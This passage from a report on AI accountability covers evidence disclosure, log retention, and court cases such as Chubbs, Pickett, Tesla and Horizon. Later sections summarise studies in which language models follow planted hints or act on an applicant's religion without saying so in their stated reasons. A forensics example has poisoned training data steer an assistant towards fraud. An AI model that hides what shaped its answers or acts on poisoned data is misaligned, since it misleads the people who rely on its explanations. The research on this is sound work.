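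Cen and colleagues found 24 proceedings in which the parties fought over disclosure of the code, and courts refused to order it in 21. They expected the outcome to depend on which legal test for scientific evidence the court used. Some American courts ask whether experts generally accept a method, while others also consider whether anyone can test it and how often it errs. State courts using the acceptance test refused in 12 of 13 cases, and state and federal courts using the broader test refused in three of four, but four cases are too few to show a difference. The three orders for disclosure are among the more recent rulings, so judges may be becoming more willing to grant it.

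The California Court of Appeal set out the case against disclosure in *The People v. The Superior Court of Los Angeles County* (2015), usually called *Chubbs* after the defendant. Police had charged Martell Chubbs with a 1977 murder. One laboratory found a DNA profile that matched him and about one in 10,000 African Americans. Cybergenetics' TrueAllele software calculated that the match was 1.62 quintillion times more probable than a coincidence. The trial judge ordered Cybergenetics to disclose the code under a protective order limiting who could see it. When the prosecution refused to hand it over, the judge excluded the TrueAllele results.

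The appeal judges reversed the order. They applied a test from civil cases, which requires a "particularized showing" that a trade secret is relevant and necessary. The defence expert had declared that only the code would allow a proper check, but had not explained how he would use it or what it might reveal. The judges also treated the defence lawyer's grasp of the published method as a reason against disclosure, because it suggested that she could understand TrueAllele without the code. Chubbs pleaded no contest in 2016, according to slides by Cybergenetics (2022).

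The same slides compare nine methods of analysing the Chubbs sample. Under the most conservative method, the match was about 10,000 times more probable than coincidence, and TrueAllele's figure was some 160 trillion times higher. All nine results pointed towards Chubbs, and the differences need not come from coding errors. But they show that a description of the general approach is little help in predicting the number a particular program will produce.

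The Superior Court of New Jersey, Appellate Division, decided the other way in *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021). Prosecutors wanted to use TrueAllele to link Pickett to a revolver and a ski mask found after a fatal shooting, and they cited more than 30 validation studies and publications. The court noted that no independent party had checked whether the code correctly carried out the published method. The version used in the case was also newer than every study the prosecution cited.

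Cybergenetics offered to let the defence expert read the code in a supervised room under video surveillance, with only a pen and paper and an automatic $1 million liability for any breach. TrueAllele's inventor, Mark Perlin, estimated that reading all 170,000 lines would take eight and a half years. The court ordered disclosure under a more workable protective order, reasoning that trade secret law exists to stop competitors from stealing information, not to hide it from a defendant. The two sides then disputed the terms of access.

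The New Jersey court also required a "particularized need", so the two rulings differ more in what the defence could show than in the test they applied. Pickett's expert had already reviewed the code of two similar programs, FST and STRmix, after courts opened them. He could therefore explain what he would look for, which Chubbs's expert had failed to do. A defendant can show this need before seeing the disputed code if an earlier court has opened a comparable system, but someone must first win access in that earlier case without such help.

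Some of the New Jersey court's evidence is in dispute. Its opinion describes coding errors in STRmix that led to misleading results. Two weeks later, the makers of STRmix (2021) published a list of what they called incorrect comments about their program. In a later case, prosecutors for the State of New Jersey denied that code review had revealed catastrophic errors in the program. In 2018, a California appeal court refused access to STRmix's code (Justia, *California v. Superior Court (Dominguez)*).

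### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

European lawmakers have tried to lower the threshold by statute. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) replaces a 1985 product liability law. People harmed by a defective product can claim compensation from its manufacturer without proving carelessness. Products now include software, except free and open-source software supplied outside a business. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires, and courts must consider the effect of any ability to keep learning after the sale. A manufacturer can't escape liability by showing that the defect arose later from a software update under its control.

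Suppose a patient has an insulin pump whose AI software sets her doses, and she is hospitalised with dangerously low blood sugar. She still has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. Under Article 9, she can ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence if she presents enough facts to make her claim plausible. A hospital record of a large dose followed by a collapse might be enough. This test is easier to meet than the Californian one, because she doesn't have to explain what she would find in the pump's log.

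At the next stage, however, the court must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and must take trade secrets into account. The manufacturer can then argue, as Cybergenetics did, that a description of the method is enough. But the court can order confidential treatment instead of refusing access. It can also require the manufacturer to present the evidence in an understandable form, which would help a patient who might otherwise receive a million lines of raw log.

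Article 10 adds presumptions for cases where the evidence is still incomplete.

| What has happened or what the patient shows | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence as Article 9 requires | The pump was defective |
| The pump broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | The pump was defective |
| An obvious malfunction in normal use caused the harm | The pump was defective |
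| The pump was defective, and the harm is typical of that defect | The defect caused the harm |
| Proof is excessively difficult even after disclosure, and a defect or causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link, or both |

The manufacturer can rebut any of these. The directive does not define "likely" in the last row. If it means more likely than not, that row would add little in a country such as Ireland, where that standard is already enough to win. It would help more in countries whose courts normally require something closer to certainty.

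Article 9 covers only evidence "at the defendant's disposal". The pump's manufacturer may have rented its AI model from another company that holds the detailed records. The patient could sue that company too, as the manufacturer of a defective component. The article does not cover records held by her hospital, because a hospital that only uses a pump is not one of the businesses the directive makes liable.

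The household in application 4,117 can't use the directive unless the refusal made someone ill. The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and the loss of private property or data, along with the financial losses that follow from them. It does not cover a purely financial loss, such as four months without housing benefit. This also rules out most harms from the AI uses listed in Annex III of the AI Act, such as losing a job or a loan because of a faulty score.

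The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 that might have helped the household. It would have let courts order providers and users of high-risk systems to disclose evidence in fault-based claims, in some cases before the claimant had sued. If a provider or user refused, the court would have presumed that it had breached the relevant duty of care. National law would still have had to recognise the household's loss. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year. The household is left with its right to appeal and whatever disclosure its national courts allow.

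The new product rules apply to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. The text originally said "after 9 December", which would have left a pump first sold on that day under neither the old law nor the new one, but a correction published in May 2026 closed this gap. Member states also have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. If a country misses the deadline, the patient could not normally rely on the directive against a private manufacturer, because directives bind states. She could ask the court to interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as possible, or try to claim compensation from the state.

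### Logs that expire before the claim does

Under the directive, a person has three years to sue from when she knows, or should know, about the damage, the defect and who is responsible. Her right to compensation ends ten years after the manufacturer placed the product on the market, or after 25 years if an injury was slow to appear. The AI Act only requires logs to be kept for six months.

If the manufacturer of the insulin pump keeps its logs only for the minimum, the dates could work out as follows.

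| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 January 2029 | The manufacturer places the pump on the market |
| 1 March 2029 | The patient collapses |
| 1 September 2029 | The manufacturer deletes the log of that day |
| 1 March 2031 | The manufacturer recalls the pump, and she learns of the defect |
| 1 March 2034 | Her three years end |
| 1 January 2039 | Her right to compensation would end in any case |

The log disappears 18 months before she has any reason to sue and four and a half years before her deadline. Even someone who understood everything on the day of the accident would have two and a half years left to sue after the log disappeared.

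The presumption for undisclosed evidence probably does not help her. It applies when a defendant fails to disclose evidence required under Article 9, which covers only evidence at the defendant's disposal. A manufacturer that deleted the log on schedule no longer has it. The directive contains no rule about destroyed evidence, so she would depend on national law, which may penalise a party for destroying records it knew it would need. A routine deletion 18 months before anyone complained would seldom be penalised on that basis.

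She might be able to rely on two other presumptions. If the manufacturer deleted the log after four months, or built a pump that could not keep one, it broke the AI Act, and she could argue that the logging rules exist partly to prevent harm like hers. The manufacturer would reply that a log records overdoses rather than prevents them. She could also argue that the missing log makes proof excessively difficult, but she would still have to show that a defect was likely, and she wanted the log to help her show that.

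Manufacturers have reasons to keep logs for longer than six months. A log can show that the patient entered the wrong weight, and a manufacturer needs evidence to rebut a presumption. But this incentive is strongest for companies that expect their logs to clear them. A company that suspects a fault does better by deleting its logs at six months, and a court can't tell the two kinds of company apart if both follow a lawful deletion schedule. Lawmakers could solve much of this problem by requiring companies to keep log entries from around the time of any reported accident until the deadline for suing has passed. This would involve far fewer people's data than keeping everything, but it would miss harms that nobody noticed in the first six months.

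### Deleted chats at OpenAI

Once a dispute begins, a court can stop a company from deleting more records. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, alleging that they had trained ChatGPT's models on its articles without permission and that ChatGPT reproduced them. Logs of users' chats could show how often ChatGPT did so. According to Cen and colleagues, the newspaper's side had asked OpenAI to preserve these logs but learned only in November 2024 that the company had not been doing so.

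On 13 May 2025, more than 16 months after the lawsuit began, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep all output logs that it would otherwise delete, including chats that users had deleted. OpenAI objected that the order violated its users' privacy, but a district judge upheld it in June. The two sides later agreed to end the general duty as of 26 September 2025. OpenAI still had to keep the logs it had already saved and continue preserving logs connected with web domains that the news publishers named.

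The court ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million anonymised chats in December 2025, and the district judge upheld the order in January 2026. When Cen and colleagues finished their study that spring, no court had decided whether OpenAI had infringed copyright.

OpenAI said that the 20 million chats were a random sample from December 2022 to November 2024. That is more than enough to estimate how often ChatGPT repeated newspaper articles in the chats that survive. But the sample can't include chats that OpenAI had already deleted, so the estimate would be too low if people who used ChatGPT to read articles without paying were more likely to delete their chats. The order also seriously intruded on the privacy of people who had nothing to do with the dispute, because it made OpenAI keep, for over four months, conversations they believed they had erased. A court could write a much narrower order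 for a housing office, because each log entry there belongs to a numbered application.

### Crash data that Tesla said did not exist

In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Florida with Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, switched on. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car ran a stop sign at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked car. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

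The car had sent a record of the crash to Tesla's servers within minutes and then deleted its own copy, so Tesla held the only accessible one. Tesla told the claimants that the data did not exist, but an independent researcher working with their side recovered it from the car's computer. In October 2025 the judge sanctioned Tesla for "willful" and "deliberate" violations, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*.

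By then the jury had found Tesla 33% responsible. It awarded about $129 million in compensation, of which Tesla owed roughly $43 million, and another $200 million to punish the company. Juries don't give reasons, so nobody can say how much the recovered data contributed to the jury's decision. Insurance Journal (2026) reported that the judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, writing that the trial evidence "more than supports" it. Tesla has appealed. Florida's attorney general and several business groups filed briefs supporting the company in July, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) page lists the case as pending.

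The claimants could find the data because the car's computer still existed and somebody knew how to read its memory. People harmed by software on a company's own servers have no such device to examine. The public learned about the data only because the case went to trial. Tesla had turned down an offer to settle for $60 million, and Fortune (2025) reported that many similar cases were settled or dismissed before trial.

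### When courts presume that the computer is right

Britain's Post Office scandal shows what can happen when a presumption favours the party that controls the records. From 1999 the Post Office installed Horizon, an accounting system built by Fujitsu, in its branches. Self-employed sub-postmasters ran most of these branches and had to make up any losses. When Horizon showed money missing, the Post Office often accused them of theft or false accounting. British courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that relied on Horizon data.

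Until 2000, prosecutors in England and Wales had to show that a computer was working properly before they could use its records. Parliament repealed that rule, and courts went back to presuming that a computer had worked unless there was evidence otherwise. A sub-postmaster who said that Horizon was wrong therefore had to find evidence of a fault. But Fujitsu held the detailed transaction data and the reports of known errors, and the Post Office often did not obtain the data or disclose what it knew. Although the prosecution formally kept the burden of proof, in practice the defendant had to explain the missing money.

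About 550 sub-postmasters overcame this with a civil lawsuit. The Post Office at first resisted disclosing Fujitsu's log of known errors, arguing among other things that it did not control the log. The claimants' expert eventually used the log and thousands of other fault reports to show that bugs could create false losses. In December 2019 the High Court found that Horizon's original version had not been "remotely robust". In April 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions because the Post Office had failed to investigate and disclose problems with the system. Parliament quashed most of the remaining convictions by statute in May 2024, and by mid-2025 the government had paid more than £1 billion in compensation.

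The error log existed during the prosecutions, so better record-keeping alone would not have prevented these convictions. A defendant who had received the log then could have used it to cast doubt on the presumption. In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice began asking for evidence on whether to change the rule. Returning to the old rule would be difficult because almost every trial now involves some computer record, such as a text message or a bank statement. A narrower rule could apply the presumption only after the party relying on a system has disclosed the system's known faults.

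## Inferring a defect from stored records

Suppose the household obtains the log entry for application 4,117, and the chain of fingerprints shows that nobody has altered it. The household's lawyer may want to use the entry to prove that a certain event happened, that the system fails too often, or that a failure caused this family's loss. Proving any of these requires something that even a perfect log does not contain.

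| Claim | What a good log supplies | What must come from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| A clerk reviewed this refusal | Who opened the case, when, and what they did | What counts as a review in law, and whether the clerk had the power and time to change the result |
| The system wrongly refuses too many people | Inputs and results for many decisions | The right answer in each case, and a standard for "too many" |
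| A fault cost this family money | The input, settings and model version behind the refusal | What a sound system would have decided, and what the refusal did to the family |

### From a logged event to a legal finding

The entry shows that clerk 27 took nine seconds to confirm the refusal, but it doesn't show whether a human could have intervened, which a court might want to know. Janssen (2026), in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, proposes a criterion for when a record can answer such questions. The record needs a "typing" that links the logged event to a legal category, and it needs the relation on which the answer depends, such as whether one piece of data came from another or whether someone's authority was valid at that moment. "Clerk 27, confirm" has neither, because it doesn't identify the click as a review or show whether clerk 27 was allowed to overrule the system.

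Janssen's best example involves two AI agents in one organisation. One is allowed to read confidential documents about a deal, and the other is allowed to send messages to the trading desk. A log records both actions as permitted. But a list of separate actions cannot show whether inside information reached the traders, because that depends on whether the message drew on the documents.

The argument is sound but nearly true by definition, because Janssen first defines a bare log as one without these details and then shows that the questions require them. Janssen concedes that the criterion may be trivial if companies' existing logs already contain both. In the housing office, the typing would be easy to add later, since any benefits lawyer can tell that a field called "income" holds personal data. Relations are harder to recover, especially between agents that pass free text to each other.

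Nobody has tested the criterion yet. Janssen has designed an experiment to do so, but recruitment has not begun. Three panels of experts would answer the same questions about the same cases. The first panel would get only a log of actions, the second would also see where data came from, and the third would get a record with both typing and relations. If the first panel did as well as the third, the criterion would be wrong or trivial.

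Janssen presents the criterion as necessary but not sufficient, since a well-organised record can still be false. It also covers only yes-or-no questions about particular events, not fairness, robustness or claims about how often a system fails.

### Whether 32 errors in 2,000 are too many

The supplier claims that at most 1% of the system's decisions are wrongful refusals. An auditor draws 2,000 logged decisions at random, has caseworkers decide them again, and finds 32 wrongful refusals, or 1.6%. The supplier replies that a system with a true rate of 1% would produce about 20 in a sample of that size, and that the other 12 are due to chance.

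The binomial distribution gives the probability of such bad luck. If C(2000, k) is the number of ways to choose k decisions out of 2,000, then

P(32 or more) = Σ C(2000, k) × 0.01ᵏ × 0.99²⁰⁰⁰⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.0078

where the sum runs from k = 32 to k = 2,000. A system that only just met the supplier's claim would do this badly about once in 128 such rechecks, and a better system would do so even less often. Bad luck is therefore a poor explanation. The 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 1.1% to 2.25%, so the excess over 1% could still be small.

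The probability that the supplier's claim is true depends partly on how likely it was before the recheck, so it can be very different from 0.78%. The American Statistical Association warned against treating such figures as the probability that a claim is true, in a statement reported in Retraction Watch's *We're using a common statistical test all wrong* (2016). Suppose the true rate must be either 1% or 2%, and the auditor was 90% sure of 1% before the recheck, perhaps because the supplier had done well elsewhere. Exactly 32 errors are about nine times as likely at 2% as at 1%. This cancels the auditor's initial odds of nine to one in favor of 1%, so the supplier's claim now has a probability of about 50%.

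The calculation also depends on how the auditor chose the cases. A sample of complaints would have a far higher error rate than the system has overall, and a sample from one bad week would mainly reflect that week. A regulator that tested 128 suppliers, all with a true error rate of exactly 1%, should expect one of them to fail this badly by chance. The result can show that the supplier missed its own figure, but if the law requires only reasonable accuracy, the auditor may also have to compare the system with the clerks it replaced.

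Even if the recheck had found no errors, the supplier could not claim an error rate of zero. A system with a true error rate p gets n decisions right in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. This probability falls to 5% when p is roughly 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three. With 2,000 faultless decisions, the auditor could say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.15%, and about 300 would support the claim of 1%. But only about 200 of the 2,000 applicants would have irregular incomes, so for them the same clean result would rule out only rates above 1.5%. An insulin pump maker who claims fewer than one dangerous dose in a million would need about three million clean records.

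### Who decides what the right answer was

All these figures depend on knowing which refusals were wrong. The log contains a score of 0.41 and the word "refuse", but not whether the household was entitled to the benefit. Caseworkers have to establish that from the original forms and the rules in force at the time. They should do so before seeing the system's answer, since people tend to agree with a result they have already seen.

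Even a few mistakes by the caseworkers can invalidate the inference. Suppose they catch every wrongful refusal but also wrongly mark one sound decision in 200 as an error. A system with a true error rate of 1% would then appear to make about 30 errors in 2,000 decisions instead of 20, and the chance of counting 32 or more would be over a third.

Janssen's planned experiment would have two people judge each case independently, settle their disagreements, and report Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that allows for chance. Allowing for chance matters when errors are rare. Suppose two caseworkers each mark 32 of the 2,000 decisions as wrong, but only 20 of these are the same. They disagree about 24 of the 44 decisions that at least one of them marked, yet they agree on 98.8% of all decisions. Kappa is 0.62, where 1 is perfect agreement.

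Software used for the rechecking can make errors of its own. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, used simple text rules to identify which option a language model had chosen. In 17.1% of the responses that could be checked, one early rule picked the option the model had just rejected. Uncorrected, this error would have raised the number of statistically significant results from four to six.

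Some decisions have no right answer to check them against. Rules determine whether a family qualifies for benefits, but not which of 50 applicants an employer should interview. An auditor of a hiring tool therefore can't count wrongful rejections as an auditor of benefit decisions could, but can still test whether irrelevant details change the tool's results.

### Decisions missing from the log

Suppose the auditor had drawn 2,200 application numbers from the front desk's list, and the system had never logged 200 of them. The 2,000 logged decisions include the same 32 errors. If all the missing decisions were right, the error rate in the sample is 32/2,200, or about 1.5%. If all of them were wrongful refusals, the rate is 232/2,200, or about 10.5%.

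The auditor could assume that the missing decisions resemble the others, which brings the estimate back to 1.6%. That assumption may be reasonable if a full disk caused the gap, but not if the system crashes on unusual applications or if someone chose what to leave out. The auditor cannot determine which of these happened from the surviving records alone.

Where the supplier has to prove its claim, the gap weakens its case more than the household's. Even if the auditor counts all 200 missing decisions as right, the chance of finding 32 or more errors at a true rate of 1% rises only from 0.78% to 2.6%. But a 1% rate allows only 22 errors in 2,200 decisions, so with 200 missing, the supplier could not show that the sample met this limit even if every logged decision were right. If the household has the burden of proof and no presumption helps it, the gap favours the supplier.

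Other records can narrow the range. If the post room's copies show that 140 of the missing applicants received approval letters, at most 60 can be wrongful refusals, and the highest possible rate falls from 10.5% to 4.2%.

### Whether the fault caused this family's loss

A high error rate proves little about whether the office wrongly refused a particular household. The office sends about 6,000 refusal letters a year, so a sample of 2,000 decisions should contain about 600 refusals. If 32 of those are wrong, the error rate among refusals is about 5%, and someone who knew nothing else about application 4,117 should guess that the office was right to refuse it.

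*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) explains that, to win compensation, a claimant usually has to show that the defendant was the "but-for" cause of the harm, meaning that the harm would not have happened without the defendant's act or fault. For the household, an expert has to compare the logged decision with what a sound system would have decided. The expert can rerun model version 3.2 with the monthly rent corrected from €180 to €780 and everything else unchanged. If the score rises from 0.41 to 0.58, the misread rent caused the refusal. If it rises only to 0.46, the system would have refused the family anyway, and the lawyer has to find another fault.

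Even then, the log does not record how four months without benefit affected the family. The office paid the arrears in July, so any remaining loss, such as an eviction or the interest on a loan, needs separate evidence. The supplier may also argue that the clerk who confirmed the refusal should have caught the mistake.

The comparison becomes probabilistic if the system makes random choices. Suppose it refuses the family in 70 of 100 runs with the misread rent and in 20 of 100 with the correct one. At least (70 − 20)/70, or 71%, of the refusals with the misread rent would be due to the mistake. That is enough for a court that asks whether the mistake more likely than not caused the refusal. If the system still refused in 40 of 100 runs with the correct rent, the minimum share would be only 43%, and the family would need more evidence.

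The but-for test fails when either of two faults would have been enough to cause the outcome. For example, one agent may misread the rent while another supplies an outdated rent limit, when either mistake alone would lead to a refusal. Correcting only one still leaves a refusal, so each company can say that its agent made no difference. *HANSARD* (2026), a proposed design for recording and investigating systems of agents, would therefore also measure what happens when investigators remove several agents at once. *AUDITA* (2026) proposes treating omissions as possible causes too, such as an agent's failure to send a stop order.

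Finding the step that went wrong is hard even with the full log. According to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), the best automated method in a 2025 comparison identified the responsible agent in 53.5% of failures but the decisive step in only 14.2%. Bakish, Dudai and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, had a language model first map how each agent's output fed into later steps. On failures from automatically generated systems, this method found the decisive step 55% of the time, compared with 46% when the same model read the raw log. On systems designed by hand, it found the step 29% of the time. An investigator could use such a method to decide where to look first, but a court should not rely on its answer alone.

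Re-running the system with one step changed can also mislead, though it seems a more direct test. Mahale (2026), in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, analysed an artificial chain of four steps, two of which had no influence on the outcome. When every step after the changed one used new random choices, a useless step and the decisive one received identical scores. Reusing the original random choices separated them in most runs. In about one run in ten, however, the decisive step also scored exactly zero, because its direct effect and its effect through a later step cancelled out. One replay in which a supplier's component shows no effect therefore does not prove that the component was harmless. Mahale wants records to include the original random choices so that investigators can recognise such cases. These results are mathematical, backed by simulations of the same chain. Mahale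 has published a plan for an experiment on a live system but has not run it.

### Reasons that the system writes for itself

If the supplier switched to a large language model, the office could have it write a reason for every refusal and store that in the log. There will be demand for these reasons, since Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions. Mahale points out that this right has applied since 2 August 2026, although the logging duties that could support an explanation start only in December 2027. Until then, the right, like the duty to register, may have little practical effect.

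*A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) calls a written explanation incomplete if it omits a factor that influenced the answer, and unsound if it cites one that did not. Both failures are possible because, as *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues, a model generates its explanation by the same process as its answer, without information about how that process worked.

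Researchers can check a model's stated reason for an answer if they planted the real reason themselves. In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to test questions, such as a remark that an expert favoured a certain answer, and checked whether models that followed a hint mentioned using it. For some kinds of hint, the models did so as little as 25% of the time. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, studied 10,506 cases in which 12 newer models had followed a misleading hint. In 55.4% of them, the model mentioned the hint in its preliminary reasoning but not in the answer shown to users, and in another 11.8% it mentioned the hint in neither. Young searched for keywords, so the counts may miss paraphrases. Even so, an office that logs only the final answer would often lose the model's only mention of what influenced that answer.

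*Hint-based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work*, a 2026 test of thirty models, found that all of them followed incorrect hints and that the GPT-5.6 models rarely reported doing so. Many of the newest models provide only a summary of their reasoning, so the office and its supplier may be unable to store the original.

The same thing happens with decisions much like the housing office's. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, gave Claude Sonnet 4 pairs of loan applications that differed in one sentence about the applicant's religion. The model approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. When the sentence changed the decision, only 12.4% of responses cited religion. In one pair, the model treated the same debt-to-income ratio as disqualifying in one application and acceptable in the other. A judge who read either explanation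 alone would have found it reasonable.

Rastogi's experiment comes closest to the case of a refusal letter that cites missing information. Small language models chose between candidates and named a fact as missing from a rejected candidate's profile. In about 32% of the specific claims, the fact was already in the profile. When it really was missing, Rastogi added it and asked the model again. This changed the model's choice more than adding an irrelevant sentence did, but the difference was statistically significant in only one of three runs.

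Written reasons still contain some information. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) asked other models to predict how 18 language models would decide slightly different cases about health, income and similar subjects. When the predictors saw a model's explanation, they made 11% to 37% fewer errors. But 5% to 15% of the explanations led every predictor to the wrong answer.

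An investigator can therefore use a stated reason as a lead and test it by changing the input. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) automated this kind of test. In 26 of 30 runs, one model misdescribed the range of numbers that a short piece of code could produce. When the researchers renamed two variables from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in only one run of 30, so the names had caused the mistake. A full investigation cost between $1 and $2. At that price, the office could test the stated reason for every refusal that someone appeals, as long as it can still run the same model.

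### Investigating with different levels of access

Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, divide an investigation into collecting, preserving, analysing and reporting evidence. What an investigator can do at each step depends on how much of the system they can access.

| | White-box | Grey-box | Black-box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within reach | Weights, training data and training process | Logs, prompts, settings and retrieved documents | Inputs and outputs |
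| In the housing dispute | The supplier | The office, if it can get the full log | The household or an outside regulator |
| Collect | All of the above, plus deployment records | Logs, prompts and stored documents | Forms, letters and test results; anything else by request |
| Preserve | Fingerprint and sign the weights and data | Freeze dated copies before they change | Keep transcripts and the reported version number |
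| Analyse | Compare weights with a sound version; trace behaviour to training examples | Match log entries; replay the parts within reach | Try many inputs, or build an imitation of the system |
| Report | A detailed account of the cause | A partial account with probabilities | A description of behaviour, with low confidence |

They apply this to an invented case in which a financial firm's AI assistant steers clients towards a fraudulent product. The model's provider traces the behaviour with high confidence to poisoned training examples. The firm can show from its logs that a suspicious document in its database does not reproduce the behaviour on its own. The regulator can show that the assistant behaved badly but not why, and by then the provider has updated the model.

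Investigators should start with the evidence that will disappear first. Dehghantanha and Homayoun rank nine kinds of evidence by how long they last, from chip memory, which the next request may overwrite, through logs and stored documents, to training data. Short-lived evidence is usually lost unless someone arranged in advance to record it. The evidence that best explains a failure is often the hardest for the injured party to obtain, because the developer holds it.

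They also want "model version attestation", a verifiable, dated link between an observed result and the exact model, settings and documents that produced it. The fingerprint in the entry for application 4,117 provides part of this link, but few outsiders have anything similar for a model they access over the internet.

The paper calls its workflow "a first scaffold, not a validated standard", and the workflow has not been tried on a set of real investigations. The confidence levels in the paper's example are part of an invented scenario, and the paper warns that tracing behaviour to training data gives indications rather than proof. Karvonen and colleagues' results give a further reason to doubt that seeing a model's internals leads to high confidence about causes. They gave an AI investigator three tools for reading a model's internal activity and asked it to predict which changes to the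 input would alter the model's behaviour. None of the tools made its predictions better than reading the transcript alone. The test excluded methods that change the input or the model's internals, because an investigator who can edit the input and run the model again doesn't need to predict the answer.

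## Measuring whether these measures work

An expert can sometimes trace a single refusal to a misread rent figure, but legislators deciding whether to require logs or risk statements need to know whether offices under such a requirement wrongly refuse fewer people. Researchers have mostly answered one of two easier questions.

| Question | What would answer it for the housing office | Who could find out |
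|---|---|---|
| Did the office meet its duty? | It published the risk statement, and every application has a log entry | Anyone with a checklist and the documents |
| Did anyone use the information? | A tenants' group quoted the statement to the council, or an appeals officer opened a log entry and found the misread rent | Someone who asks the readers |
| Did harm fall? | The office wrongly refused fewer families, or repaid them sooner | Someone who decides a sample of cases again |

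An organisation can obey a rule without helping the people it is meant to protect. American food producers, for example, obeyed the sesame rule but left people with sesame allergies worse off. The searches of New York employers' websites and of the two German registers examined only compliance, and the New York researchers could not fully determine even that.

The second question can't be answered until someone names the disclosure's intended readers. Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026), in *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience*, ask whom an AI disclosure is for and what decisions it might inform. (Wallace works for Partnership on AI, which publishes recommendations on disclosure, and Allison-Hope advises it.) They discuss an Anthropic report, written partly for governments, security teams and rival developers, that described attackers the company had stopped. A researcher could test that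 report by asking those readers whether they found the same attackers on their own systems, but a risk statement addressed to "the public" is much harder to test.

### Why a fall in harm is hard to show

To show that a duty reduced harm, the housing office would need to know how many people it wrongly refused before the duty began, and few offices have ever counted. If the old forms survive, caseworkers can use a sample of them to decide those cases again, but data protection rules may have required the office to destroy the forms.

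Where disclosure is voluntary, careful firms may disclose more because they have less to hide. Suppose ten suppliers with a 2% error rate publish it, and ten with a 6% rate do not. A researcher comparing the two groups will find that the publishers' error rate is a third of the others', even if publishing changed nobody's behaviour. A law that forced the other ten to publish could then leave the average unchanged at 4%.

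Compulsory rules avoid this problem, but they tend to take effect for everyone on the same day. In December 2027, the EU's duties on risk management, logging and rights assessment all start to apply to new Annex III systems. If wrongful refusals fall in 2028, the cause could be any of these duties or better models. The laws on frontier models allow even fewer comparisons, because the few developers they cover sell the same models in California as elsewhere.

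When a harm is rare, counting how often it happens gives almost no information about whether a law prevents it. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 2% a year and a law halves that chance. The probability of ten years without a catastrophe is 90% with the law and 82% without it, so ten such years are barely evidence that the law worked.

For more frequent harms, the figures often come from the companies the law is meant to control. Suppose a new law requires AI suppliers to report incidents, and the number of reports rises from 40 to 60 a year.

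| | Year before the law | Year after the law |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents that happened | 200 | 150 |
| Share that suppliers reported | 20% | 40% |
| Reported incidents | 40 | 60 |

Someone who saw only the last row would conclude that the problem had grown by half, although the number of incidents had fallen by a quarter. Underreporting can also make a bad law look effective. If incidents rise to 250 and frightened suppliers report only 10% of them, the official figure falls from 40 to 25.

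A second list of incidents can help estimate the share that suppliers do not report. Suppose tenants' advice centres record 50 incidents each year. In the first year, 10 of these also appear among the suppliers' 40 reports, which suggests that suppliers report about 20% of incidents and that about 200 happened. In the second year, 20 of the 50 appear among the suppliers' 60 reports, which suggests a reporting share of 40% and a total of 150. Ecologists estimate fish populations in much the same way. The estimated total will be too low if conspicuous incidents tend to reach both lists. The method also requires matching entries between the lists, which outsiders may not be able to do with California's anonymised incident summaries.

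### Scores for what AI developers publish

The best-known measure of openness among AI companies is the Foundation Model Transparency Index. (Foundation models are general-purpose models on which other products depend.) *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 developers on 100 indicators, such as whether a company discloses the size of its training data or gives outsiders enough detail to repeat its risk tests. The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and just under 41 in 2025. IBM scored 95 in 2025, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

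The fall in 2025 is partly due to changes in the index itself. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* notes that this was the first edition to update the indicators. It also added companies, including xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek, which all scored below average. Without those three, the 2025 average would be about 46, still well below the 2024 average of 58. Some companies clearly became less open. AI21 Labs, for example, published its training computation, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025.

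The rise in 2024 also needs careful interpretation, because that year the researchers began asking companies to submit reports. Companies published previously unpublished information on an average of 16.6 indicators each, so scoring companies can lead them to publish more, at least for a while. In 2025 the five index companies that belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, all ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues suspect that large developers want to avoid a low rank but gain little from a high one.

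The index loosely answers the first question, since it measures whether companies publish information, even if no law requires them to. It can't show whether anyone acted on IBM's disclosures or whether IBM's models harm fewer people than xAI's.

### A trial of model cards

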